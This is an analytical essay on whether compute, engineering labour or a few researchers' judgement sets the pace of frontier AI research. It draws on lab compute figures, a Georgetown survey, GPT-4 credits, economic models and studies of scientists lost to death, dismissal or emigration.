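OpenAI's power use gives the clearest record of its growth, because the company has disclosed the figures. Its computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Computing grew nearly 17-fold while power grew less than tenfold, because newer chips do more per watt. Even so, another million H100-equivalents at the 2025 level of efficiency would need about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

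Memory limits how much of a chip's speed a lab can use, because a processor sits idle while it waits for data. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation than usual for the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, because it has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly.

The world's supply of AI computing power is growing quickly, but more slowly than the leading labs' demand for it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some suppliers' shipments are growing much faster. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023,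 as Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

For now, labs can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. They can't keep increasing their share for many more years. Once their share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world makes chips and connects them to power.

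Anthropic was short of compute in 2026. It rented a data centre from SpaceX with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Amodei said that the company was working "as quickly as possible" to provide more compute, as Parekh's newsletter *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* recounts. If each chip counts as about one H100, the deal added nearly a fifth to the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Part of the shortage was in compute for customers, but researchers use the same chips. SpaceX had chips to spare because its own AI team was reportedly getting only 11% of their theoretical speed when training models, compared with 40% or more for competitors, so chips were not that team's only constraint.

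The latest hardware may be making compute for experiments scarcer relative to AI labour. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If labs' own chips changed in the same way, their capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than their capacity to test the agents' ideas.

### A survey that points the other way

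*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a Georgetown University study, analysed answers from a much larger group of researchers, more than 500 people in the United States who build or study AI systems. Most did not put compute first when asked what held them back. Some 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

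The researchers also asked what respondents would spend the extra money on first if their project's budget doubled. About half would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and only about a fifth would buy more or better compute. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or available researchers more often than for lack of compute. In the previous two years, 43% had not rejected any project for lack of compute.

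Three quarters of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute. Asked about the past decade, 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress, more than for any other factor, but only 40% expected the same of the next decade. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31% for the past decade to 53% for the next.

Very few of these people can have been doing the kind of work a frontier lab does. Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked in universities and 29% in industry. The team found them through LinkedIn profiles and papers in leading AI journals and conferences. It sent out most of the questionnaires in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. The industry respondents reported using about as many chip-hours on their most compute-intensive project as the academics did, which would be very unlikely if they worked at OpenAI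 or Google DeepMind. The respondents who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough of it, and frontier labs use far more than even those respondents did.

A university group also has to compete with industry salaries to hire another good engineer, whereas a frontier lab can offer millions and the new recruit may still have to wait for chips. So the survey is good evidence that talent was scarcer than compute for most American AI researchers in 2022, but weak evidence about frontier labs in 2026.

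Gelles and colleagues also asked a different question from Forethought's interviewers. They asked people what limited their projects at the time, while the interviewers asked what would limit a company with 900 times the labour. A researcher could truthfully answer "talent" to the first question and "compute" to the second. There is a similar difference in Anthropic's account of its own future, as The Decoder describes it. Compute alone limits the pace in the scenario where AI improves itself without people, but the bottleneck the company already reports is human review of code.

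## The view that the whole engineering workforce sets the pace

Reviewing code is one of many jobs that delay a good idea. People also have to clean the data, keep thousands of chips working together, find bugs, and build the tests that show whether a model has improved. On this view, a lab's pace depends on how much of this work its staff get through and how well they do it. AI that takes over ordinary engineering should then speed up progress a lot, even if it never produces an original idea.

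### Who built GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) ends with an unusually detailed list of who did what. For pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, OpenAI named 68 different people. Only 15 of them worked on optimization and architecture, the part of the job closest to inventing better methods. Many people appear under several headings:

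| Work on pretraining | People named |
|---|---|
| Data | 36 |
| "Training run babysitting" | 24 |
| Optimization and architecture | 15 |
| Distributed training infrastructure | 14 |
| Compute cluster scaling | 10 |
| Hardware correctness | 8 |

Babysitting a run means watching it day and night and fixing whatever breaks. The titles of the 18 core contributors to pretraining show a similar balance. Eleven were responsible for the machinery or for carrying out the run, including its speed, its uptime, the network, and whether the chips were calculating correctly. Five led or managed work on optimization or architecture, and two looked after the dataset.

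The later stages also needed many people. OpenAI credited 39 people with contributing datasets for reinforcement learning and alignment, 21 with testing the model's capabilities, and eight with investigating contamination, which happens when test questions leak into the training data. Contamination makes a model look better than it is, so a lab that misses it may draw the wrong conclusion about which ideas worked.

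A count of names shows where OpenAI put its people, but not how much slower the project would have gone without them. Someone who spent a week on a dataset may get the same credit as someone who spent a year, and the 15 people working on optimization and architecture could have produced most of the improvement. GPT-4 is also an old model.

The overlap between the lists is more informative. Seven of those 15 people also babysat the run, including Jakub Pachocki, who led all of pretraining. Either this job needed the judgement of OpenAI's best researchers, or OpenAI had too few other people who could do it. If it had too few people, more engineers (or AI that can do their work) would also give top researchers more time to choose experiments.

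### Where the hours go

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses matter a lot, but their descriptions suggest that these tasks take little dedicated time. All eight said that engineering and debugging can take a lot of time.

One interviewee estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Another had spent at least a month implementing versions of sparse attention, which saves compute by letting each word in a text attend to only some of the others. They thought an AI that could implement and run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their work. If the other 40% still took as long, they could do at most 2.5 times as much work. A third interviewee thought the same AI would save only "hours or days in a multi-month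 project".

The third interviewee also gave a reason to doubt that labs can separate engineering from research so neatly. Writing the code for a new method yourself forces you to notice every decision it involves, and you need to remember those decisions when the results look wrong. A researcher who hands over the coding may therefore save time but understand the experiment less well.

Owen sorted the tasks by how easily the interviewees thought AI could do them. Writing a first version of an experiment, debugging and monitoring training runs seemed easiest, while choosing a research direction and interpreting results seemed hardest. It was unclear how well AI would do at detailed planning, making code efficient, and organising training across many chips. One interviewee pointed out that published papers rarely describe how to deal with faults in large clusters, so models have had little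 chance to learn it.

Six of the eight expected AI to mostly assist them over the following five years. The other two expected it to write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. Within two years, some of Anthropic's strongest engineers were handing almost all their coding to AI, so those two were closer to being right. Expectations had changed by August and September 2025, when Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Many leading researchers now think AI will be able to automate AI research itself.

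Owen's interviews may understate the engineering work at a frontier lab, because only three of the interviewees worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. People who worked on large experiments described running them as a serious challenge, while people who worked on small ones barely mentioned it.

Hours spent on a task are also an imperfect guide to what sets the pace. If an engineer debugs one experiment while another is running on the chips, faster debugging may not bring the next result any sooner. The interviews are good evidence that engineering fills researchers' days, but weaker evidence that projects would finish much earlier without that work.

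### More people for the same progress

Computer chips are the best-known case of a technology that improved steadily while the research effort behind it grew. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

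Bloom and colleagues calculated the 18-fold increase by dividing the industry's research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of such workers the money could have hired, not a headcount. It therefore includes spending on equipment, and a researcher on three times the average wage counts as three people. Other ways of adding up the spending gave increases of 8 to 26 times. Research productivity, meaning progress per unit of this effort, halved about every ten years.

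A group of fixed size probably couldn't have kept Moore's law going unless its members became many times more productive. But the figures don't separate people from equipment, so they can also support the view that equipment was the scarce input. A few people may also have made most of the important choices while the number of people carrying them out grew. And some of the spending may not have been necessary, since chip companies could afford more research as their market expanded.

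Other sciences have also come to depend more on groups. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 by 2000. In the 1950s, the most heavily cited papers were more likely to have a single author. By the end of the century, a team's paper in science or engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Expensive equipment can't be the whole explanation, because the share of mathematics papers with more than one author also rose, from 19% to 57%.

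This is evidence against the idea of the lone genius, but it does little to show whether a lab needs a dozen people or a thousand. A typical team of three or four would fit easily within the small group that Zuckerberg wants. Good researchers may also find collaborators more easily, in which case the team is partly a result of their ability.

### One weak step

The quality of ordinary engineering may matter as much as the quantity. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) takes its name from the seals in the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but was destroyed because one kind failed.

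In the model, making a product takes n tasks. A worker's skill at a task, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives their work on average. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%. Leaving out capital, and for a fixed number of tasks, the expected value is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With ten tasks and a q of 0.99 for each, the product keeps about 90% of its value. If every q is 0.95, it keeps 60%. If nine workers have a q of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.5, it keeps 46%. Adding a second worker with a q of 0.5 to the tenth task wouldn't help, because Kremer assumes, as Rosen did, that quantity can't replace quality within a task.

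The final training run largely fits this model, because corrupted data or chips that calculate wrongly can ruin the result however clever the architecture is. The search for ideas fits it less well, because a lab whose first nine experiments fail can still use the tenth. The model is therefore a good reason to want careful people in every job on a big run, but a weaker reason to want them on every small experiment.

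It also gives a reason to hire fewer, better people. Raising one worker's q from 0.95 to 0.99 adds nearly seven times as much value when the other nine workers are at 0.99 as when they are at 0.8. Companies with excellent staff will therefore bid most for the next excellent person, so similar workers end up together. Amodei's preference for 100 excellent people over a mixed company of 1,000 fits this well. Someone can believe every engineering job matters and still think hiring thousands more engineers would be a mistake.

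Kremer also considers work done in stages, where people can catch a mistake before they waste more effort on the product. The best workers then belong in the last stages, because a mistake there destroys a more valuable product. That might be why the head of GPT-4's pretraining was among the people watching the run.

If AI takes over some steps, the remaining ones become more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) assumes that workers have a fixed amount of time, so they can spend more of it on each remaining task once a machine does the others. An engineer who no longer writes routine code might check the data more carefully, for example. Part of the gain therefore comes from better work on the tasks AI can't do, and a count of coding hours saved would leave that part out. The machine's work still has to be good enough, because the quality of every task, including those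 done by machine, multiplies the value of the final product.

### Ten times the staff

People who accept all this can still doubt that a larger workforce would speed up progress much. Two factories make twice as many cars as one, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) uses this difference to explain why doubling everything that goes into research need not double progress.

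The usual measure of the loss is the parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda). If a lab multiplies its staff by N, their useful output rises by a factor of N^λ. With an exponent of 0.4, ten times the staff produces 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times the output. This counts only the effect of adding people and assumes that they have enough chips.

| λ | Output with 2× the staff | Output with 10× the staff | Output with 100× the staff | Staff needed to double output |
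|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3× | 2.5× | 6.3× | 5.7× |
| 0.75 | 1.7× | 5.6× | 32× | 2.5× |
| 1 | 2× | 10× | 100× | 2× |

Nobody knows the right value for a frontier lab. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* uses 0.4, which Greenblatt, its main author, chose as "around the harshest penalty" he had heard of. He thought the figure came from studies of software engineering. Bloom and colleagues use 1 for their main results and 0.75 as a check. At 0.75, the 18-fold rise in effort behind Moore's law counts as only about a ninefold rise. They say that economists have no agreed value. Some have considered values above 1, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.

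The penalty is probably worse when a workforce grows quickly. Doubling the number of researchers within a year could cause a lot of duplication and force employers to hire less able people, while the same growth over decades might cause much less of either. If the exponent is 0.4, the two- to threefold yearly growth in frontier labs' staff adds only about 30% to 55% a year to useful output, compared with about 70% to 130% if it is 0.75. The labs kept hiring anyway, which suggests they thought the extra output was worth paying for, although total staff includes many people who do no research.

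Even a low exponent may overstate what very large workforces can produce. In the formula, enough people can produce any amount of output. Trammell thinks this is implausible, because some steps have to follow others. His example is trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, since they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. He argues that a project can use only so many researchers at any moment, and that better tools for dividing and combining work raise that limit.

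AI workers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. But they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell thinks physicists might have worked out quantum mechanics more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with just Einstein and Bohr, who had different biases. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much faster the larger groups solve it. Researchers have barely studied this.

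A better reply from defenders of the workforce view is that AI can make workers faster as well as more numerous. Faster workers, like those in Cotra's time-warp bubble, avoid most of this penalty. At an exponent of 0.4, a lab would need about 316 times the staff to match its existing staff working ten times as fast. At 0.75, it would need about 22 times.

The difference is still large when the calculation includes compute. In Greenblatt's formula, with experiment compute held fixed, making everyone ten times as fast speeds up software progress by a factor of about 3.5, while hiring ten times as many people speeds it up by only about 1.7 if the exponent is 0.4. But someone still has to monitor a three-month training run for three months, however fast the engineers work.

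AI that writes code can make an engineer faster, as when it produces a working fix in a minute. It can also be more like a larger staff, as when an engineer has to read and correct the output of ten AI agents. All four of Owen's interviewees who discussed reliability warned that people would have to check unreliable AI's work, which could cancel the benefit if it took too long. Checking is fairly quick when a bug makes a program crash, since the engineer can run the program again, but much slower when the program runs without an error and gives the wrong answer.

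## What other sciences show about losing top scientists

Credits, budgets and interviews show how labs divide up their work, but not how fast AI would have advanced without particular people. Other sciences have suddenly lost leading scientists to early death or political persecution, and economists have studied these losses as natural experiments.

### Unequal output and the Ortega hypothesis

A small share of scientists write a large share of the papers. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number who had written n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three, and one with ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, this rule implies that about 61% of authors write only one, and the 6% who write ten or more account for about 45% of all papers.

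That doesn't settle who moves a science forward, because the prolific few may depend on everyone else. The Ortega hypothesis, credited to the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, is that top research rests on a mass of work by middling scientists. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole disagreed in 1972. They found that physicists mostly cited work by a small elite, and suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

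Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, tested Ortega's idea on papers published in 2003 across the life, health, physical and social sciences. In every field, highly cited papers referred to highly cited earlier work more often than less cited papers did. This is evidence against Ortega, whose idea implies that both groups should refer to middling work about equally often.

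But citations are a poor measure of the kind of help Ortega had in mind. Scientists rarely cite the people who kept the equipment running or cleaned the data, and they may cite a famous paper partly because it is famous. To find out whether a field needs its top scientists, we have to look at what happens when it loses them.

### What collaborators lose when a star dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with about 10,000 elite life scientists in the United States, roughly the top 5% by funding, citations, patents and honours. They picked out the 112 who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They followed 5,267 medical-school faculty members who had written at least one paper with one of these stars, and matched nearly all of these coauthors with a similar scientist whose own star collaborator had lived.

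After a star's death, the collaborators' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues weighted each paper by how often scientists cite its journal. Some of the fall came from papers the collaborators could no longer write with the star, but their output of other papers also fell by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and output showed no sign of recovering.

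The average star had 47 of these collaborators. If all 47 were equally productive, a 5 per cent drop in their independent work meant the field lost about two and a half people's worth of it, as well as everything the star would have written.

The collaborators seem to have suffered mainly from losing the star's ideas. Those whose research topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output (adding up the relevant coefficients), compared with about 6% for the others. Collaborators who had worked at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere. The star's connections to the panels that award government grants also made no measurable difference. Gaps in current teams can't explain much of the decline, since the average collaborator had last published with the star nine years earlier. Azoulay and colleagues couldn't rule out that the loss of other favours, such as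 a word with a journal editor, played a part.

This is good evidence that a top scientist makes other people more productive. But it covers only people who had worked with the star, and the loss may have affected them the most.

### What the rest of the field does

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, also looked at everyone else in the field. They used a larger group of 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and some after a long illness. For each recent paper from a star's laboratory, they used a search algorithm to find other papers on the same topic, by any author, and called these a subfield. That gave them 3,076 small subfields, averaging 76 papers each by the year of the death. They compared these with 31,142 subfields in which a similar star had lived.

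After a star scientist died, their collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. These non-collaborators had been writing nearly nine tenths of the papers, so their smaller percentage gain outweighed the collaborators' loss. Total output rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The shift grew over time, and five years after the death, the non-collaborators' extra papers fully made up for the collaborators' missing ones. These totals exclude the star's own papers, which the subfield also lost.

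The extra papers were not minor ones. Azoulay and colleagues ranked every paper by its eventual citations, compared with all biomedical papers from the same year, and estimated the change separately at each level:

| Citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators after the death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Second quarter | +1% (not distinguishable from zero) |
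| Third quarter | +3% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but drew on research from outside it and were less likely to build on the star's papers.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had waited because they didn't want to compete with a dominant figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% where the star had been in the more heavily cited half, compared with about 4% for the rest. The stars hadn't been keeping them out through grants or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government grant panel and only three had edited a journal. Newcomers also seem to have been slower to enter subfields where researchers worked closely together, but this evidence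 is weaker.

So a star can matter a great deal to collaborators even though the field can replace the star within a few years, and may even benefit from new approaches. That counts against the view that a few irreplaceable people set a field's pace. It doesn't show that Ortega was right, though, because the newcomers weren't necessarily ordinary scientists, and some may have been stars in neighbouring subfields. They would also presumably have worked on something else if the star had lived, so part of the gain in one subfield may have been a loss in another.

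### Dismissals and bombs

Nazi Germany provides a rare chance to compare the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings and equipment. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from the universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed many university facilities. Both kinds of loss were much greater in some departments than in others. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used those differences to estimate how each kind of loss affected research.

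Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Dismissing a star did much more damage than dismissing an average scientist. Waldinger attributes this to stars' key role in attracting other successful scientists.

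*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, describes other work by Waldinger that supports this explanation. Doctoral students suffered when star supervisors left Germany, but the colleagues who stayed were no less productive. Departments that lost a star therefore seem to have declined mainly because they attracted weaker people afterwards. These findings are weak evidence about the pace of science as a whole, because many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad.

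The departments may have recovered from the bombing because universities could rebuild, so their recovery doesn't show that equipment is unimportant. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied equipment that is harder to replace. They collected about a hundred fires, floods, crimes and other disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America, leaving out any that killed or injured people. They then compared 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists at other institutions. The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers, or 18% fewer after weighting by impact, and their average output had still not recovered 20 years later. The fall was about twice as large for their best papers as for the weaker half.

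The lasting damage came from losing things the scientists had made themselves, such as instruments, specimens and specially bred animals. After a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002, one researcher said the worst loss was genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered after about two years. Even after losing specialised equipment, scientists in older laboratories often recovered by changing what they worked on.

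Chips are generic equipment in this sense, because a lab that loses some can use others if it can get them. Availability matters more in AI than it did for the scientists in this study. An AI lab's code, training data and records of past experiments are more like the genetic strains. The lab can back them up in case of fire, but a researcher who leaves for a competitor can't legally take them. Some of what looks like the researcher's talent may therefore come from materials that stay with the lab.

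### A sudden supply of top mathematicians

American mathematics, by contrast, suddenly gained many excellent people after the Soviet Union collapsed. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and many settled in the United States.

The Soviet newcomers were much more common in some fields than in others. For decades the Soviet authorities had read mathematicians' letters abroad and restricted where they could publish, so Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans who worked on typically Soviet topics with Americans whose fields the newcomers barely touched. Hardly anyone had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so the Americans hadn't chosen their fields with its collapse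 in mind.

The Americans whose research overlapped most with the émigrés' became less productive. They were less likely to write an outstanding paper, and the weaker ones were more likely to move to a less prestigious university or stop publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés had greatly increased total output. Students of émigrés did better than other students at the same university, but students of Americans with Soviet-like research programmes did worse, and the losses outweighed the gains.

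The Americans did have something to learn from the newcomers. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the New York Times in 1990 that the visits had been "fantastic". But mathematics departments had a limited number of jobs and journals had a limited number of pages, so each newcomer's success left less room for others.

The result suggests that adding first-rate researchers may do little for total output when something else is scarce, as people who emphasize compute expect at AI labs. But the number of papers is a particularly bad measure of progress when journal space limits that number. If better papers replaced worse ones, mathematics could have advanced faster even though the number of papers stayed the same.

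AI workers could compete with a lab's researchers for chips, as the émigrés competed with Americans for jobs, especially if the AI workers ran their own experiments. AI that mainly writes and repairs code for people who already have chips is more like a good assistant than a rival mathematician, and nothing in the Soviet case suggests that assistants reduce output.

### From medical schools to AI labs

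In their study of subfields, Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, where equipment costs so much that one team or a handful of large ones dominate the field. Frontier AI is more like particle physics than medicine in this respect. The average star in their study received $16.6 million in government health-research grants over a career. In 2025, OpenAI was on course to spend that much on developing models about every 16 hours.

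An outsider who wants to take over a dead biologist's line of research needs a laboratory and a grant. Taking over a line of frontier AI research may require billions of dollars' worth of chips, so the possible successors mostly work at the same lab or at a few competitors. That should make top AI researchers harder to replace than top biologists, at least for ideas that need large-scale tests.

A head of research at an AI lab can decide who gets chips, whereas almost none of the star life scientists in the study had a say in who got grants. One AI leader's choices therefore probably affect more of the work than a star biologist's would. The departure of a leader who backs a poor approach might free a lot of compute for a better one, but a weaker successor to a leader with excellent judgement can waste just as much.

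Secrecy also makes top scientists harder to replace, and Soviet mathematics gives an idea of how much. Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up whole areas of mathematics in Moscow. According to Borjas and Doran, American mathematicians did far less in those areas than their numbers would lead one to expect, because no equivalent pair had happened to start the work there. Similarly, a few Americans developed the study of manifolds in the 1950s, and Soviet mathematicians never matched them. These differences lasted for decades even though both countries had plenty of able people.

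This is some of the best support in this literature for the view that a few originators matter, although it is a historical interpretation and not a measured effect. AI labs are much less isolated than Soviet mathematicians were. They can try each other's products on release and constantly hire each other's staff. Competitors to o1 appeared within a few months, which suggests that secrecy delays other labs but doesn't stop them.

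When a researcher moves between AI labs, such as from Google to Anthropic, the new employer gains most of what the old one loses. A scientist's death, by contrast, removes their knowledge from the field. The German dismissals are a closer parallel, since many of those scientists also continued their work elsewhere. Because researchers who change labs are still doing AI research, their departures can show more about their value to the company they left than about how fast the field would have moved without them.

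Replacing a star probably also takes much less time in AI than in biology. The full effect of losing a biologist took several years to show among collaborators, and newcomers needed about five years to make up for the loss. Azoulay and colleagues attribute part of the lag among collaborators to grants that last three to five years, whereas an AI lab can reassign its chips almost at once. A five-year delay would be enormous in AI, where the compute needed for a given capability may be falling tenfold a year.

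The studies of deaths also look at the loss of only one star at a time. Their elite is about 5% of the profession, which would be 150 people at a lab with 3,000 technical staff. Losing one of those 150 would be a much weaker test of the elite view than losing the few dozen people who, on that view, decide what the lab tries. When a star biologist died, many other excellent scientists could move into the subfield, but a lab that lost all its best researchers at once would have nobody comparable to promote. The German departments that lost many scientists within a few years are a closer comparison, and their output stayed lower in the long run.

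## How much good judgement about experiments is worth

When a department loses a star, it loses the star's judgement, knowledge and reputation at once, so the studies of deaths and dismissals can't show how much the judgement alone was worth. People who think a few researchers set the pace of AI usually have in mind their judgement, particularly their research taste. There is very little data on how much researchers differ in taste. Several groups have recently tried to measure taste in AI models, and some gave human experts the same test.

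### Twice the findings from the same chips

Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 200 small experiments a month, and one in 20 of the ideas it tests improves the model. It finds ten improvements a month. If someone with better taste chose the ideas and one in ten worked, the lab would find 20 with the same chips. At the old success rate, it would have to run 400 experiments to find that many, which would take twice as many chips. This is why *TastyBench*, a 2025 research update by Parv Mahajan and two co-authors, describes taste as a "compute efficiency multiplier".

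Better choices are worth more than the extra chips, because someone would also have to build, run and interpret the other 200 experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling software progress through experiment compute alone takes about 4.7 times as much compute.

Good choices also make the results easier to trust. Suppose an experiment on a useless idea has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The lab with ten real improvements also gets nine or ten flukes from its 190 useless ideas, so nearly half of its apparent successes are false. The lab with 20 real improvements gets nine flukes, less than a third of its apparent successes. Each fluke wastes more compute when the lab tests it again at larger scale. A researcher who can spot flukes in the data also saves that compute. *TastyBench* counts this skill and experiment design as tactical taste, as distinct from strategic taste, which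 means choosing the right problem.

The value of taste depends a lot on how often ordinary researchers' experiments fail, which labs rarely publish. If one idea in 20 works, someone who chose perfectly would find at most 20 times as many improvements as ordinary researchers do, but if half of them work, only twice as many. Improvements also differ in size, so someone with excellent taste might find bigger ones rather than more of them.

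### The gap between researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how many times as much progress a top researcher's choices would produce as a median researcher's from the same experiments. It calls this ratio the "median to top taste multiplier". The top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile for taste, roughly the best person in a lab of a thousand. In August 2026 two of the group's forecasters put the ratio at 4 and a third put it at 4.35. One of the two who chose 4 had previously used 3.7. Each number is the middle of a range the forecaster considers plausible.

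These numbers have a weak basis, since they are mostly the forecasters' own judgement. The group has also cited a survey with 12 responses, but warned readers not to put much weight on it. Surveys like this record opinions about taste, not whose experiments worked. The rise from 3.7 to 4 came partly from a test of taste that another organisation, P-Zero Research, had not yet published.

In the group's model, each step up the bell curve of researchers multiplies taste by about the same factor, and the survey answers roughly fitted that pattern. With a ratio of 4, it gives:

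| Researcher's percentile | Progress from the same experiments, relative to the median researcher |
|---|---|
| 50th | 1× |
| 90th | 1.8× |
| 99th | 2.8× |
| 99.9th | 4× |

So how much the best people matter depends on how many of the lab's experiments they choose. If a thousand researchers each choose their own and have equal shares of the chips, the lab's taste is the average of everyone's, which is only about 11% above the median. Losing the three best people would reduce its findings by about 1%. If the best person chose every experiment, the lab would learn about 3.6 times as much as when everyone chooses their own. Replacing that person with someone at the 99th percentile would then reduce the lab's findings by nearly 30%.

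Real labs are somewhere between these extremes. As first published, the AI Futures Project's model used the average. A critic objected that top researchers also set the direction for everyone else, and the group replied that it had meant to use something other than the average but ran out of time. The choice of whether to use the average matters far more than whether the ratio is 3.7 or 4.35. If a lab could go from median taste to the best taste in all its experiments, its software progress would be four times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, getting the same speed-up by buying chips would take about 22 times the experiment compute.

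### Choosing between proposals

Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, did well on one test of taste and badly on another. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project described preliminary results from P-Zero that put Opus 5 level with "expert humans" on tasks whose answers can be checked, but it gave no score and didn't say who the experts were.

In the same month, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reported that Opus 5 did about as well as guessing when choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Another Claude model wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs, the same researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both. The model has to say which one that researcher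 preferred.

Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way because there are so few pairs.

The difference between 60% and 77% may look modest, but it grows when a lab has many ideas to choose from. Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas, of which 50 would work, and can test only 100. The table shows roughly how many of the 50 it would find if a judge ranked all the ideas and the lab tested the top 100, assuming that the judge's errors follow a bell curve:

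| How often the judge prefers a working idea to a useless one | Working ideas found | Compared with choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5 | 1× |
| 60% | 9 | 1.7× |
| 69% | 13 | 2.6× |
| 77% | 19 | 3.7× |

A judge who is right 77% of the time would therefore find about twice as many working ideas as one who is right 60% of the time. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows which of the safety proposals would have worked.

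The human score of 77% also applies only to pairs where someone saw a clear difference. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that people still felt strongly about after discussion, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about what would work, 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% to one person having misread the text. Either these researchers' taste was unreliable or most of the proposals were about equally good. None of the ten had more than four years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about the few dozen people who are supposed to set a lab's pace.

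Some of the models' errors look fixable. The instructions told both the models and the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models did anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question, right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little before answering and couldn't search the web. People and models might both do better with more time.

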